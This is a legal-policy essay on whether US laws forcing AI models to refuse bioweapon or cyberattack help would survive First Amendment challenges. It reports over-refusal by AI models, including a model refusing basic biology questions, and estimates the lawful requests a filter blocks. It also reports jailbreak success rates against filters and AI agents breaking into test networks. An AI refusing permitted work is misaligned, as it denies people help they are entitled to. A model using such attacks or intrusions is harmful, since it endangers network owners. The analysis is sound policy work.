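The stricter standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm. It asked the Court to accept the legislature's prediction that such a link existed, which relied on competing psychological studies. Justice Antonin Scalia rejected that argument, writing for the majority that a state must identify an "actual problem" and that, because it bears the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

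Nearly all the studies showed only a correlation, and the effects were tiny. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main expert also admitted that violence on television had effects of about the same size, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. California restricted neither, and Scalia thought this omission alone was enough to defeat the law.

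A court that followed *Brown* would make the same comparison for AI, asking what a person can do with a model that they could not do with a search engine.

The government would prefer to rely on *Holder*, the decision on expert help for designated terrorist groups. In that case, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before courts give weight to its conclusions. That standard suits a danger like biological attack, because nobody can run an experiment on a real attack and a legislature that waited for proof would act too late.

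But Roberts tied this deference to national security and international affairs, where he thought judges knew least. Congress could claim that deference more easily than a state legislature could. The government in *Holder* also supported its case with findings that Congress wrote into the statute and a sworn statement from a State Department official. A claim that AI is dangerous would deserve less weight without such evidence.

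Not every justice who voted to strike down the law in *Brown* accepted Scalia's reasoning. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Roberts, found the law invalid because its wording was imprecise, and he warned the Court not to assume that a new technology is the same as an older one, or to dismiss legislators' judgement too quickly. Judges reviewing a refusal rule might therefore accept an expert prediction about an attack that has never happened, but still demand solid evidence on matters researchers can measure, such as uplift.

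### Evidence on biological weapons

Models do very well on written tests of biological expertise. In 2025, Götting and colleagues gave models and virologists the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 percent correctly, while the virologists, who could search the internet, averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their specialities. This result counts against the argument that a model only repeats what any library holds, since virologists with internet access could not find many of the answers.

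Novices also do better on tasks outside the lab when a model helps them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy on written questions, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds on computer-based tasks. Those who could use models were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports how the company tested the model, described a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it.

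The advantage largely disappeared when researchers moved the test into a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or with the leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus. The models' safety filters were off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

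This trial is the most useful so far for a developer challenging an output ban. It compared the source the law would restrict with the sources it would leave alone, as Scalia did with video games and cartoons, and found no significant difference in the main result.

However, the trial does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had designed it expecting about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to succeed. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. A statistical analysis done afterwards estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

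That range runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The uncertainty would count against the government under *Brown*, but under *Holder* it could argue that a possible doubling justifies acting when the harm might be a pandemic.

The trial is also out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts to see what had gone wrong in one task, choosing DNA fragments and then joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group who asked for the right fragments. Only 12 of them succeeded, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, which raises the success rate for the hands-on work from 21 percent to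 as high as 41 percent. The models had often given bad advice, and the paper found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. If they are right, a model would not have to teach an attacker very much. But the same point could weaken the government's case, because ordinary courses and videos teach basic skills.

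Current models still have weaknesses in laboratory work. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best agents met about 41 percent of the criteria for matching the laboratory's decision. Short hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had not applied it.

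Newer system cards report harder tests, though many of these measure the model alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments and another that measures how much of a simulated laboratory project it can carry out by itself. Such tests show the model's knowledge but not its uplift, which depends on comparing a person who has the model with a person who has a search engine.

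A government that wants to defend a refusal rule would do well to fund a larger laboratory trial with current models before passing the law. The trial should include people with some scientific training as well as novices. Trained people can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so they may gain more from the same model. Someone already troubleshooting a weapon in a laboratory is also more likely to have such training.

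The student's textbook question needs no uplift trial, because the answer is in any library. The government has the best chance of proving uplift when a person asks for advice on their own failed laboratory step, but the published trials do not yet prove it.

### Evidence on cyberattacks

The evidence of new ability is much clearer for AI agents that attack computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range in every completed run without human help. AISI had not planted a route into the range. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

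GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favoured the model because no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards. Testing without safeguards helps the government's case as much as it hurts it, because it shows what the model can do when they are absent.

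In September 2026, a comparable rise in attacks had not yet appeared, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, which lets AI agents search a network for weaknesses. The software made their attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper.

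Either side could quote the NCSC's statement. The government would point to the rise in attacks and to the agency's phrase "an uplift in capability". A developer would answer that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks, and that the attackers relied on cheap open models or on people who illegally resell access to commercial ones. If attackers already use models that an American law cannot reach, stopping a company's hosted model from answering may change little.

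Uplift is therefore real for cyberattacks, but much of it consists of doing familiar things at lower cost. A court could reasonably count that as harm, since an attacker who can try more targets is more dangerous. The court would find it harder to treat this as proof that a particular piece of exploit code gave someone an ability they could not get elsewhere. That might be true of code for a flaw nobody has repaired, but not for an old, published one.

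The same abilities help defenders. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that the head of the NCSC has said AI helps people find and repair flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of the Linux operating system's core repaired more than a thousand in a single month. EFF cites an open letter from security experts who objected to the June 2026 export order because it kept the best models from the people who repair software. The government could reply by citing Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, who warned in September that attackers will benefit more than defenders for now because automated defences are not yet reliable.

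The government's best cyber evidence comes from tests of AI agents, but it needs evidence least there, because a ban on intrusions regulates conduct rather than speech. The tests provide much less evidence about whether a model should be allowed to explain a security flaw to a person who asks.

### Lawful users whom a filter would stop

A restriction on speech fits badly if it stops many people who pose no danger. California's game law failed partly because the state said it was helping parents, but the ban also applied to children whose parents did not object. A refusal rule has a similar problem. Malicious requests are rare and no filter is perfect, so the rule would also block many people with harmless requests.

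Suppose a model receives 10 million questions, of which 100 are malicious. A filter catches 95 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the rest. It stops 95 malicious questions, lets five through, and refuses about 50,000 lawful ones. Fewer than one in 500 blocked questions is malicious, even though the filter classifies more than 99 percent of all questions correctly.

These rates are within the range developers have published. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A second version, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. The table applies those rates to the same 10 million questions and assumes that each filter catches 95 of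 the 100 malicious ones.

| False-alarm rate | Lawful questions refused | Lawful refusals for each harmful question stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | About 50,000 | About 526 |
| 0.38 percent | About 38,000 | About 400 |
| 0.05 percent | About 5,000 | About 53 |

The average rate understates the burden on the people most affected. A filter for biological weapons hardly ever blocks a question about cooking or taxes. If all 50,000 false alarms came from 500,000 biology questions, the filter would block one in ten of them, and scientists would bear nearly all the burden.

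Some scientists already complain that AI models refuse harmless questions. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, reports that a Claude Opus model refused to explain DNA structure and a basic term from genetic sequence analysis, yet discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses in the same week. In September 2026, the researcher and a colleague asked six models about a method for preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the other five answered. The two scientists tested only one question, and the refusal was the company's own choice. But legal penalties for answering questions that should be refused would probably make mistaken refusals more common.

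The filter also stops fewer determined attackers than 95 percent suggests, because someone whose question is blocked can reword it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 40 percent. In practice the attempts are not independent, and a company can suspend an account after several warnings, which is a good reason to monitor accounts as well as filter single answers.

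In reply, the government would compare the harm each error does. A wrongly refused scientist loses some time and can often consult a colleague, a journal or another model. If even one of the 95 blocked questions would have led to a successful attack, the law might save thousands of lives. This is a strong policy argument, but under strict scrutiny the government must also show that it could not have stopped the 95 while refusing fewer of the 50,000. A company could, for example, send each blocked question to a slower and more accurate second filter, or let the user prove a professional need. A statute that simply required refusal would use neither method.

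### Information the law would leave available

A law can also restrict too little, leaving most of the danger in place. Scalia called California's game law "wildly underinclusive" because it singled out games and ignored books, cartoons and films. A refusal rule for AI models would not cover libraries, search engines or instructional videos, even though participants in the 2025 laboratory trial found videos more useful than any single model.

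The government could answer that a model is different because it responds to the user's specific problem. California made a similar argument about video games because players take part in the violence. Scalia dismissed it by pointing to choose-your-own-adventure books and said that all good literature is interactive. The government's argument about models is better because it concerns practical results that a laboratory trial can measure. If people with a model could complete work that people with a search engine could not, it would not matter that both sources are interactive. The evidence has not yet shown that difference, which is another reason to repeat the trial with newer models.

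A legislature does not have to solve the whole problem at once. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a rule that barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money. The rule still let candidates' committees ask for money and the candidates write thank-you notes. The Court upheld it anyway, five to four, because a state may focus on its most pressing concern. The government could make the same argument for a rule that covered AI models but not libraries.

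Open-weight models are a harder gap for the government to explain, because they offer the same kind of tailored help that the law would forbid. An American statute could bind American developers, but it would do little to stop people from running a Chinese model at home. In the bede.im test, all four open-weight models answered the question that Claude Opus 5.5 refused. The molecular biologist who graded the answers gave the best two of them 85 percent and gave Claude Opus 5 75 percent. For a question like that one, the refusal kept a lawful user from getting the answer from one company, but it would not have stopped an attacker from getting it from an open-weight model.

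The government's reply depends on open models being less capable than closed ones. If the best open models are some months behind, a rule for closed models delays attackers and gives defenders time to prepare. Judge Warren accepted a similar argument about delay in the hydrogen bomb case. The argument is most persuasive for the newest abilities, such as those in the AISI test, and weakens as open models catch up. A statute that permanently listed forbidden subjects would therefore fit worse over time. One that covered only help unavailable from open models would stay justified but need frequent revision.

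### Less restrictive alternatives

Even if models add to the danger, the government must explain why it restricted speech before trying something else. A law can fail on this point under intermediate scrutiny too. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept protesters 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics, because the state had not seriously tried other tools, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors.

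The leading developers already train their models to refuse weapons requests. In *Brown*, the games industry already had its own age ratings, and Scalia held that California had no compelling interest in closing the "modest gap" they left. Justice Stephen Breyer objected that about 20 percent of people under 17 could still buy games rated for those 17 and older. Scalia replied that no government has a compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress toward its goals.

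That reasoning transfers poorly to weapons, because one more person with a working biological weapon could do enormous harm, while one more teenager with a violent game makes little difference. A company can also drop its safeguards to attract customers, and a single careless developer could undo the others' caution. The government's best evidence for a mandate would be an actual developer whose model freely gives dangerous help with weapons.

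A law could let models help people who have proved that they work in a recognised laboratory or security team. Such a system is workable, since Anthropic already limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations. It would greatly reduce the 50,000 lawful refusals, but amateurs and students still could not get those answers.

The government might object that credentials do not prove good intentions. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist at an army laboratory. Illegal resellers could also share a verified account with strangers. These objections justify monitoring verified users, but they do not explain why the law should refuse all of them.

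Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence resembles that of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A law requiring this DNA-synthesis screening would regulate the sale of a physical product and restrict hardly any speech. It would apply whether the buyer got instructions from a model or from a library. Gounder describes gaps in the present screening, so a court might well ask why Congress had not closed them before restricting speech.

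The government could reply that screening misses some attacks. An attacker might not need to order DNA, might split an order among several suppliers, or might already have a sample of the pathogen. Screening also doesn't stop cyberattacks. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that recommends nine layers of defence. According to the summary, cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, while a state programme mostly has to be deterred. This supports treating refusals as one layer among several, but it also means the government would have to justify the speech restriction by the protection it adds to the other layers.

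One alternative is to prosecute users who commit crimes, which leaves every lawful user free to ask about weapons. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, the Supreme Court said that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it. An AI company's records of a user's conversations could help prosecutors prove intent.

Punishing offenders works well for ordinary crimes but badly for the worst ones. Punishment comes too late for the victims of a biological attack, and an attacker who expects to die will not fear it. Many hackers work from countries that will not extradite them. A court would probably accept this argument for mass-casualty weapons, but would find it less persuasive if the law also covered minor computer intrusions by people within reach of American police.

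**Better computer security.** The NCSC found that standard practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw, which suggests a way to reduce cyberattacks without restricting speech. After the AISI test, the agency told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Governments could require hospitals and power companies to take such measures. Governments could fairly object that organisations have ignored this advice for years and that agents now find the neglected weaknesses in minutes. But a legislature that had never required the repairs would be in much the same position as Massachusetts in *McCullen*.

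Leaving texts about cyberattacks out of a model's training data might reduce its hacking ability only slightly, because a model that is good at programming in general may be able to work out much of what is missing.

The method may work better in biology, where more depends on specific facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data of small models. This did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities, and long attempts to retrain them on the subject failed. The models could still use the missing information if a user supplied it in the conversation.

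Unlike any filter, data removal remains in place when someone downloads the model, which makes it the most promising safeguard for open-weight developers. A legal duty to remove material would still be a restriction based on subject matter, and it would deny the knowledge to vaccine researchers as well as attackers, with no second filter or credential check to restore researchers' access. The government could reduce that objection by letting developers keep a complete version of the model on their own servers for verified users.

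## A challenge followed through court

Suppose a state legislature decides not to wait for better evidence or to try the alternatives first. It passes this short statute:

> 1\. No AI model offered in this state may (a) give expert-level assistance with a biological weapon, or (b) carry out a cyberattack or give anyone material uplift in one.
>
> 2\. No developer may offer a model in this state until the attorney general has certified that it complies with section 1.
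>
> 3\. A developer must pay up to $1 million for each violation.

Section 1 is an output ban that uses the phrase "expert-level assistance" from the state laws on catastrophic risk. Section 2 adds a release licence. Three plaintiffs sue the attorney general in federal court: a company that sells a chatbot and a coding agent, a vaccine researcher who subscribes to the chatbot, and a university group that publishes an open-weight model.

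### Who may sue

A federal court can hear a claim only if at least one plaintiff has standing to bring it. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury, past or imminent, that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy.

The company has the easiest case because the statute regulates it directly. It does not have to break the law and wait for a penalty before suing. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court let the plaintiffs sue before they were prosecuted because they faced "a credible threat of prosecution". They had helped the two groups before the ban and wanted to do so again, and the government had already charged about 150 people under the statute. A new AI law would have no record of prosecutions. But in *Virginia v. American Booksellers* (1988), the Court saw no reason to assume that a state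 would leave a newly passed law unenforced.

The company must still name something it wants to do that the law forbids. If it told the judge that its model already refuses all weapons requests, it would undermine its standing to challenge section 1(a). Defense Distributed made a similar mistake when it added a Second Amendment claim to its New Jersey case. It asserted a right to make guns, but Krause found no allegation that anyone had tried and failed to print one. The AI company should therefore describe answers its model gives now and would have to stop giving, such as troubleshooting for vaccine laboratories. Section 2 injures the company more simply, by keeping its next model off the market until an official acts.

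The researcher would have a harder time showing standing. Some of the plaintiffs in *Murthy* claimed a right to read other people's censored posts, a theory the Supreme Court called "startlingly broad". The Court required a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker", such as the academics had in *Mandel*. A paying subscriber whose question the chatbot refused to answer probably has such a connection.

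She must also prove that the law caused the refusal. The company may have had its own reasons, and if so it could keep refusing even after the court blocked the law. Her best evidence would be an answer the model gave before the law took effect, its refusal of the same question afterwards, and a company statement attributing the refusal to the law. She could avoid much of this problem by joining the company's suit, since the court needs only one plaintiff with standing for each claim.

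The university group's injury is that it cannot safely publish its model. Section 1 doesn't specify who is liable when a stranger gets a forbidden answer from a downloaded copy, which the group cannot control. The group should specify which of its model's answers the law forbids, since Defense Distributed's complaint failed partly because it didn't identify which of its files New Jersey had restricted. The group must also connect the release to speech. Because weights may not be speech, it may do better to rely on its users' rights.

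### Facial and as-applied challenges

The company wants the court to strike down the whole statute. This is called a facial challenge, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* the Supreme Court said it had deliberately made such challenges "hard to win". They often depend on guesses about how officials will enforce a law, and they can stop officials from applying it in valid ways. Outside free-speech cases, a challenger usually has to show that a law has no valid applications. The First Amendment standard is easier to meet because the challenger only has to show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its "plainly legitimate sweep".

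The lower courts in *Moody* had considered little beyond the main feeds of the largest platforms. Nobody had worked out whether the Florida and Texas laws also applied to Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy or payments on Venmo. In a facial challenge, a court must identify everything the law regulates, decide which applications are invalid, and compare them with the rest.

For section 1, that list would include chatbots, coding agents, search engines' AI summaries, and tools that translate foreign virology papers into English. The state could validly stop an agent's break-in or help for a known attacker, but penalising help for a vaccine laboratory would probably be unconstitutional.

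*United States v. Hansen* (2023) shows how the Supreme Court compares a law's valid and invalid applications. Under the overbreadth rule, a court may strike down a law because it silences other people, even if the state could validly punish the challenger. But the invalid applications must be realistic and far out of proportion to the valid ones. The Court counted conduct that was not speech, such as smuggling people across the border and forging immigration papers, among the valid applications. It found the invalid side "pretty much blank". Hansen could not name one prosecution for protected speech in 70 years, and relied on hypothetical cases such as a minister welcoming undocumented people to church.

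This method favours the state on section 1(b) because every intrusion by an agent counts as a valid application, so the company would probably lose a facial overbreadth challenge to that section. Section 1(a) concerns mainly advice, so the company should attack it separately. It might point out that a filter could refuse many lawful questions for each harmful one it stops. The state would answer that these are the filter's mistakes, since the statute forbids only expert-level help with a weapon. That answer is good under *Hansen*, where the Court compared what the statute itself prohibited. The company therefore needs examples of innocent people whose requests the ban's wording covers, such as scientists who need the same troubleshooting as a weapon-maker. Without evidence of how common these requests are, the outcome of a facial challenge to section 1(a) is uncertain.

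The state may also ask the judge to save the law by reading an intent requirement into it, as the Supreme Court did in *Hansen*. The Court refused a similar request in *Holder* because Congress had required the helper to know about the group's connection to terrorism, but had not required an intent to further terrorism. Section 1 names a model and mentions no state of mind, so *Holder* is the closer precedent. A federal judge cannot settle what a state law means, but can ask the state's highest court to do so, as the Supreme Court did in *American Booksellers*.

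The vaccine researcher could win even if the company's facial challenge failed, because she could bring an as-applied challenge like the counsellor's in *Chiles*. A judge could bar the state from penalising the company for answering her and leave the rest of the statute in force.

An as-applied challenge is easier to win because it covers less, but a win would not protect researchers who use other companies' models. The Congressional Research Service says that a challenge that reaches beyond the plaintiff's own situation must meet the facial standard "to the extent of that reach", so the company would need evidence about biologists in general to protect every biologist in the state. Justice Clarence Thomas would still make as-applied suits the normal route, since he wrote separately in *Hansen* that the overbreadth rule has no basis in the First Amendment's text or history.

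### What the wording tells a developer

A law is void for vagueness if it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if its standards are so loose that officials can enforce it selectively. Courts apply this rule more strictly to laws that restrict speech. However, the Supreme Court held in *Holder* that someone whose conduct a law clearly forbids cannot challenge the law for being vague about other people's conduct. The company should therefore base its vagueness claim on borderline answers.

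In *Holder*, the Court rejected a vagueness challenge to a ban on "expert advice or assistance", a phrase similar to the wording of section 1(a). But Congress had defined that phrase by the source of the advice. "Expert-level" refers to the quality of the advice, and the draft does not specify which expert sets the standard. Models have already outscored virologists on written laboratory questions, so almost any competent answer about laboratory work might count as expert-level.

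A court would probably find section 1(a) clear enough for an openly stated weapons project, because it includes the words "with a biological weapon." Those words don't help when the same procedure could be used to make a vaccine, so it is an open question whether the section is clear enough for dual-use research.

New Jersey's law on printable guns shows how a legislature can write a clearer rule. Defense Distributed conceded that the law plainly covered some of its files, but argued that the phrase "may be used" was vague because a file useful to one programmer might be useless to another.

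Krause rejected this argument in February 2026 for two reasons. First, the statute excluded most computer code. It covered only design files and similar instructions stored as a digital model, and only those with a particular function. Second, whether a file could perform that function was a question of fact about the file, regardless of the user's skill. She wrote that the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt addresses close cases.

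Her reasoning supports a rule based on whether a program breaks into a computer when someone runs it. It counts against a "material uplift" standard, because uplift depends on the user's skill. A novice may gain a great deal from an answer that is useless to a specialist. Uplift also depends on what other sources offer, so an answer could be illegal in January and lawful in June if a free model had become able to give it by then. Even the eight-week laboratory trial in 2025 could not establish how much models helped novices, and a developer's filter has to classify each answer almost instantly.

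The state could reply that uplift is a fact, even if it is hard to prove. But the draft does not specify how much uplift is material, for whom, or compared with what. Courts tolerate more uncertainty in a law with civil penalties, although civil cases lack the criminal standard of proof that Krause relied on. A court would probably find the phrase too vague to apply to advice and code. The ban on carrying out a cyberattack would probably survive, at least for a plain break-in.

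### Stopping the law while the case continues

The plaintiffs would ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends enforcement until the judge decides the case. They must show that they will probably win, that without the injunction they will suffer harm a later judgment cannot repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour them. The Supreme Court said in *Murthy* that they must also make a "clear showing" of standing at this stage. Courts usually treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable, but the plaintiffs should sue promptly, because xAI's delay helped Minnesota defeat the company's first request for an injunction.

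The state would argue that the public interest favours caution, as Judge Warren did in the hydrogen bomb case. That argument is stronger against an order blocking the whole statute than against one that lets the company answer questions from a known vaccine laboratory. Requesting the narrower order would also avoid the problem in *Moody*, because the plaintiffs would need less evidence about the law's other applications.

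A judge might reasonably suspend the certification rule, which has no deadline, protect answers to the researcher, and leave the ban on intrusions in force. The order would protect only the plaintiffs, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect everybody. An order protecting a chatbot company would still benefit its users, but a rival company would need its own order.

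Speed matters because a model may be obsolete before its case ends. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts that two lower courts agreed the counsellor in *Chiles* had standing but refused her an injunction. *Holder* took 12 years, and Defense Distributed, which sued in July 2018, still has no ruling on whether its files are speech.

### Removing the invalid parts

If part of the statute is invalid, the court must decide whether the rest can stay in force. Judges normally remove the invalid part if the remainder works by itself and the legislature would still have wanted it. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), for example, the Supreme Court deleted the words "or indecent" from a federal law on online messages to minors and kept the ban on obscene ones.

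State law determines whether the valid parts of a state statute survive when a court strikes down the rest, and many legislatures include a clause saying that they should. SB 3261, the unenacted Illinois bill, has no such clause, but a general Illinois statute treats Acts as severable unless they provide otherwise.

The judge could remove section 2 of the model statute without affecting section 1. In section 1(b), the judge could delete the words on material uplift and keep the ban on carrying out a cyberattack. Section 1(a) is harder to repair because the same words cover both the attacker and the vaccine researcher. The judge could forbid particular applications of it, but only the legislature could write a better rule.

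### Redrafting the clause

The legislature could begin by requiring that the developer know the user plans an attack. The law would then resemble the federal ban on teaching weapon-making and would probably survive, but it would apply only when attackers reveal their plans. The legislature could instead require only that the developer know its model gives dangerous help, perhaps because a tester reported it. That version would also cover help given to attackers who hide their purpose. It would need a stronger justification, however, because this kind of knowledge does not make the answer part of a crime. Both versions would spare a careful company from a penalty for one unexpected answer, but they may discourage companies from looking for problems.

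If the law excluded published information, as the state frontier AI laws do, it would not cover the student's textbook question, and the state would not have to defend a ban on information that libraries already offer. But it would be unclear whether the exclusion covered answers that a model assembles from scattered sources.

Because the states' exclusion does not count foundation models as public sources, an answer could remain forbidden even if anyone can get it from a free Chinese model. The legislature could count answers from open-weight models as published, but then a single foreign release could cancel much of the ban.

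Exempting verified researchers would let the company answer the vaccine laboratory. Defense Distributed now screens its customers to comply with New Jersey's law, so such checks are possible. For safety testing, the legislature could again borrow from the Illinois bill, which did not count giving someone a model primarily for evaluation as deploying it. Verification would still exclude amateurs and people who need anonymity. Officials could also abuse the power to decide who is a researcher, so the statute should set objective criteria. The university group could not use the exemption, because it cannot check everyone who copies its weights.

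A list of specific pathogens, toxins and acts would do the most to reduce the vagueness, because developers could check the list instead of guessing what "expert-level assistance" means. It would also reduce mistaken refusals in the rest of biology. The law would still be content-based, since the ban would depend on subject matter. The list might miss a new danger, and updating it would let officials expand a speech restriction. The legislature should therefore require public notice, reasons and court review for each addition. For cyberattacks, the law could ban entry into a computer without the owner's permission and drop the word "uplift".

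Replacing certification with penalties after the fact would remove the statute's clearest prior restraint. It would also give up the chance to stop a dangerous model before release, which matters most for open weights because nobody can recall them. Mark and Scher would oppose this change. They note that the government created the Federal Aviation Administration only after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and argue that with AI, a response after the disaster may come too late.

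The state may still need an urgent order during a lawsuit. The statute should require the attorney general to prove the danger to a judge, with short deadlines like those the Supreme Court read into the customs law on obscene imports. This would reduce the risk of open-ended censorship, but the judge would have little time to assess technical or secret evidence. An order blocking answers would still be a prior restraint, so following this procedure would not guarantee that the order was upheld.

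With these changes, the statute would read:

> 1\. A developer may not let its model help a user if the developer knows the user intends to use the help in a biological attack or an unlawful computer intrusion.
>
> 2\. A developer that knows its model gives unpublished help with a listed act involving a listed pathogen or toxin may not offer that help to an unverified user.
>
> 3\. A developer may not knowingly let its agent enter a computer without the owner's permission.
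>
> 4\. Only a court may impose a penalty or order a change to a model, and the state must prove the violation. A temporary order lapses after 14 days unless a judge extends it after a hearing. The court must decide the case within 60 days of that hearing.
>
> 5\. If a court holds any part or application of this Act invalid, the rest remains in force.

In the table below, "settled" means the statute's text or established precedent gives the answer, "probable" means precedent favours it, and "open" means a court could reasonably decide either way.

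| Request | Original draft | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook answer about a pathogen | Probable: the student's answer is protected if the ban covers it | Settled: the draft does not restrict the student's answer |
| Laboratory troubleshooting for a weapon | Probable: the state may forbid it if the user has revealed the plan, but not for a vaccine researcher with the same question | Probable: section 1 is valid. Open: whether section 2 is valid for an unverified user whose purpose is unknown |
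| Working exploit code | Probable: "material uplift" is too vague. Open: whether the First Amendment covers code for someone who only runs it | Probable: the state may forbid it if the developer knows of a planned intrusion. Settled: the draft does not restrict it otherwise |
| Agent told to carry out an intrusion | Settled: the state may ban the break-in. Open: whether it may penalise a developer that took every precaution | Settled: the state may ban the break-in. Probable: it may penalise a developer that knowingly allows it |

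Section 2 of the final draft would be the hardest part to defend, because it keeps information from people who may have done nothing wrong. A court would probably apply strict scrutiny, and the state would need stronger evidence of uplift than the published trials provide. Even if the state had that evidence, the university group could bring an as-applied challenge, because it would have to withhold its whole model if it could not remove the dangerous knowledge by changing the training data.
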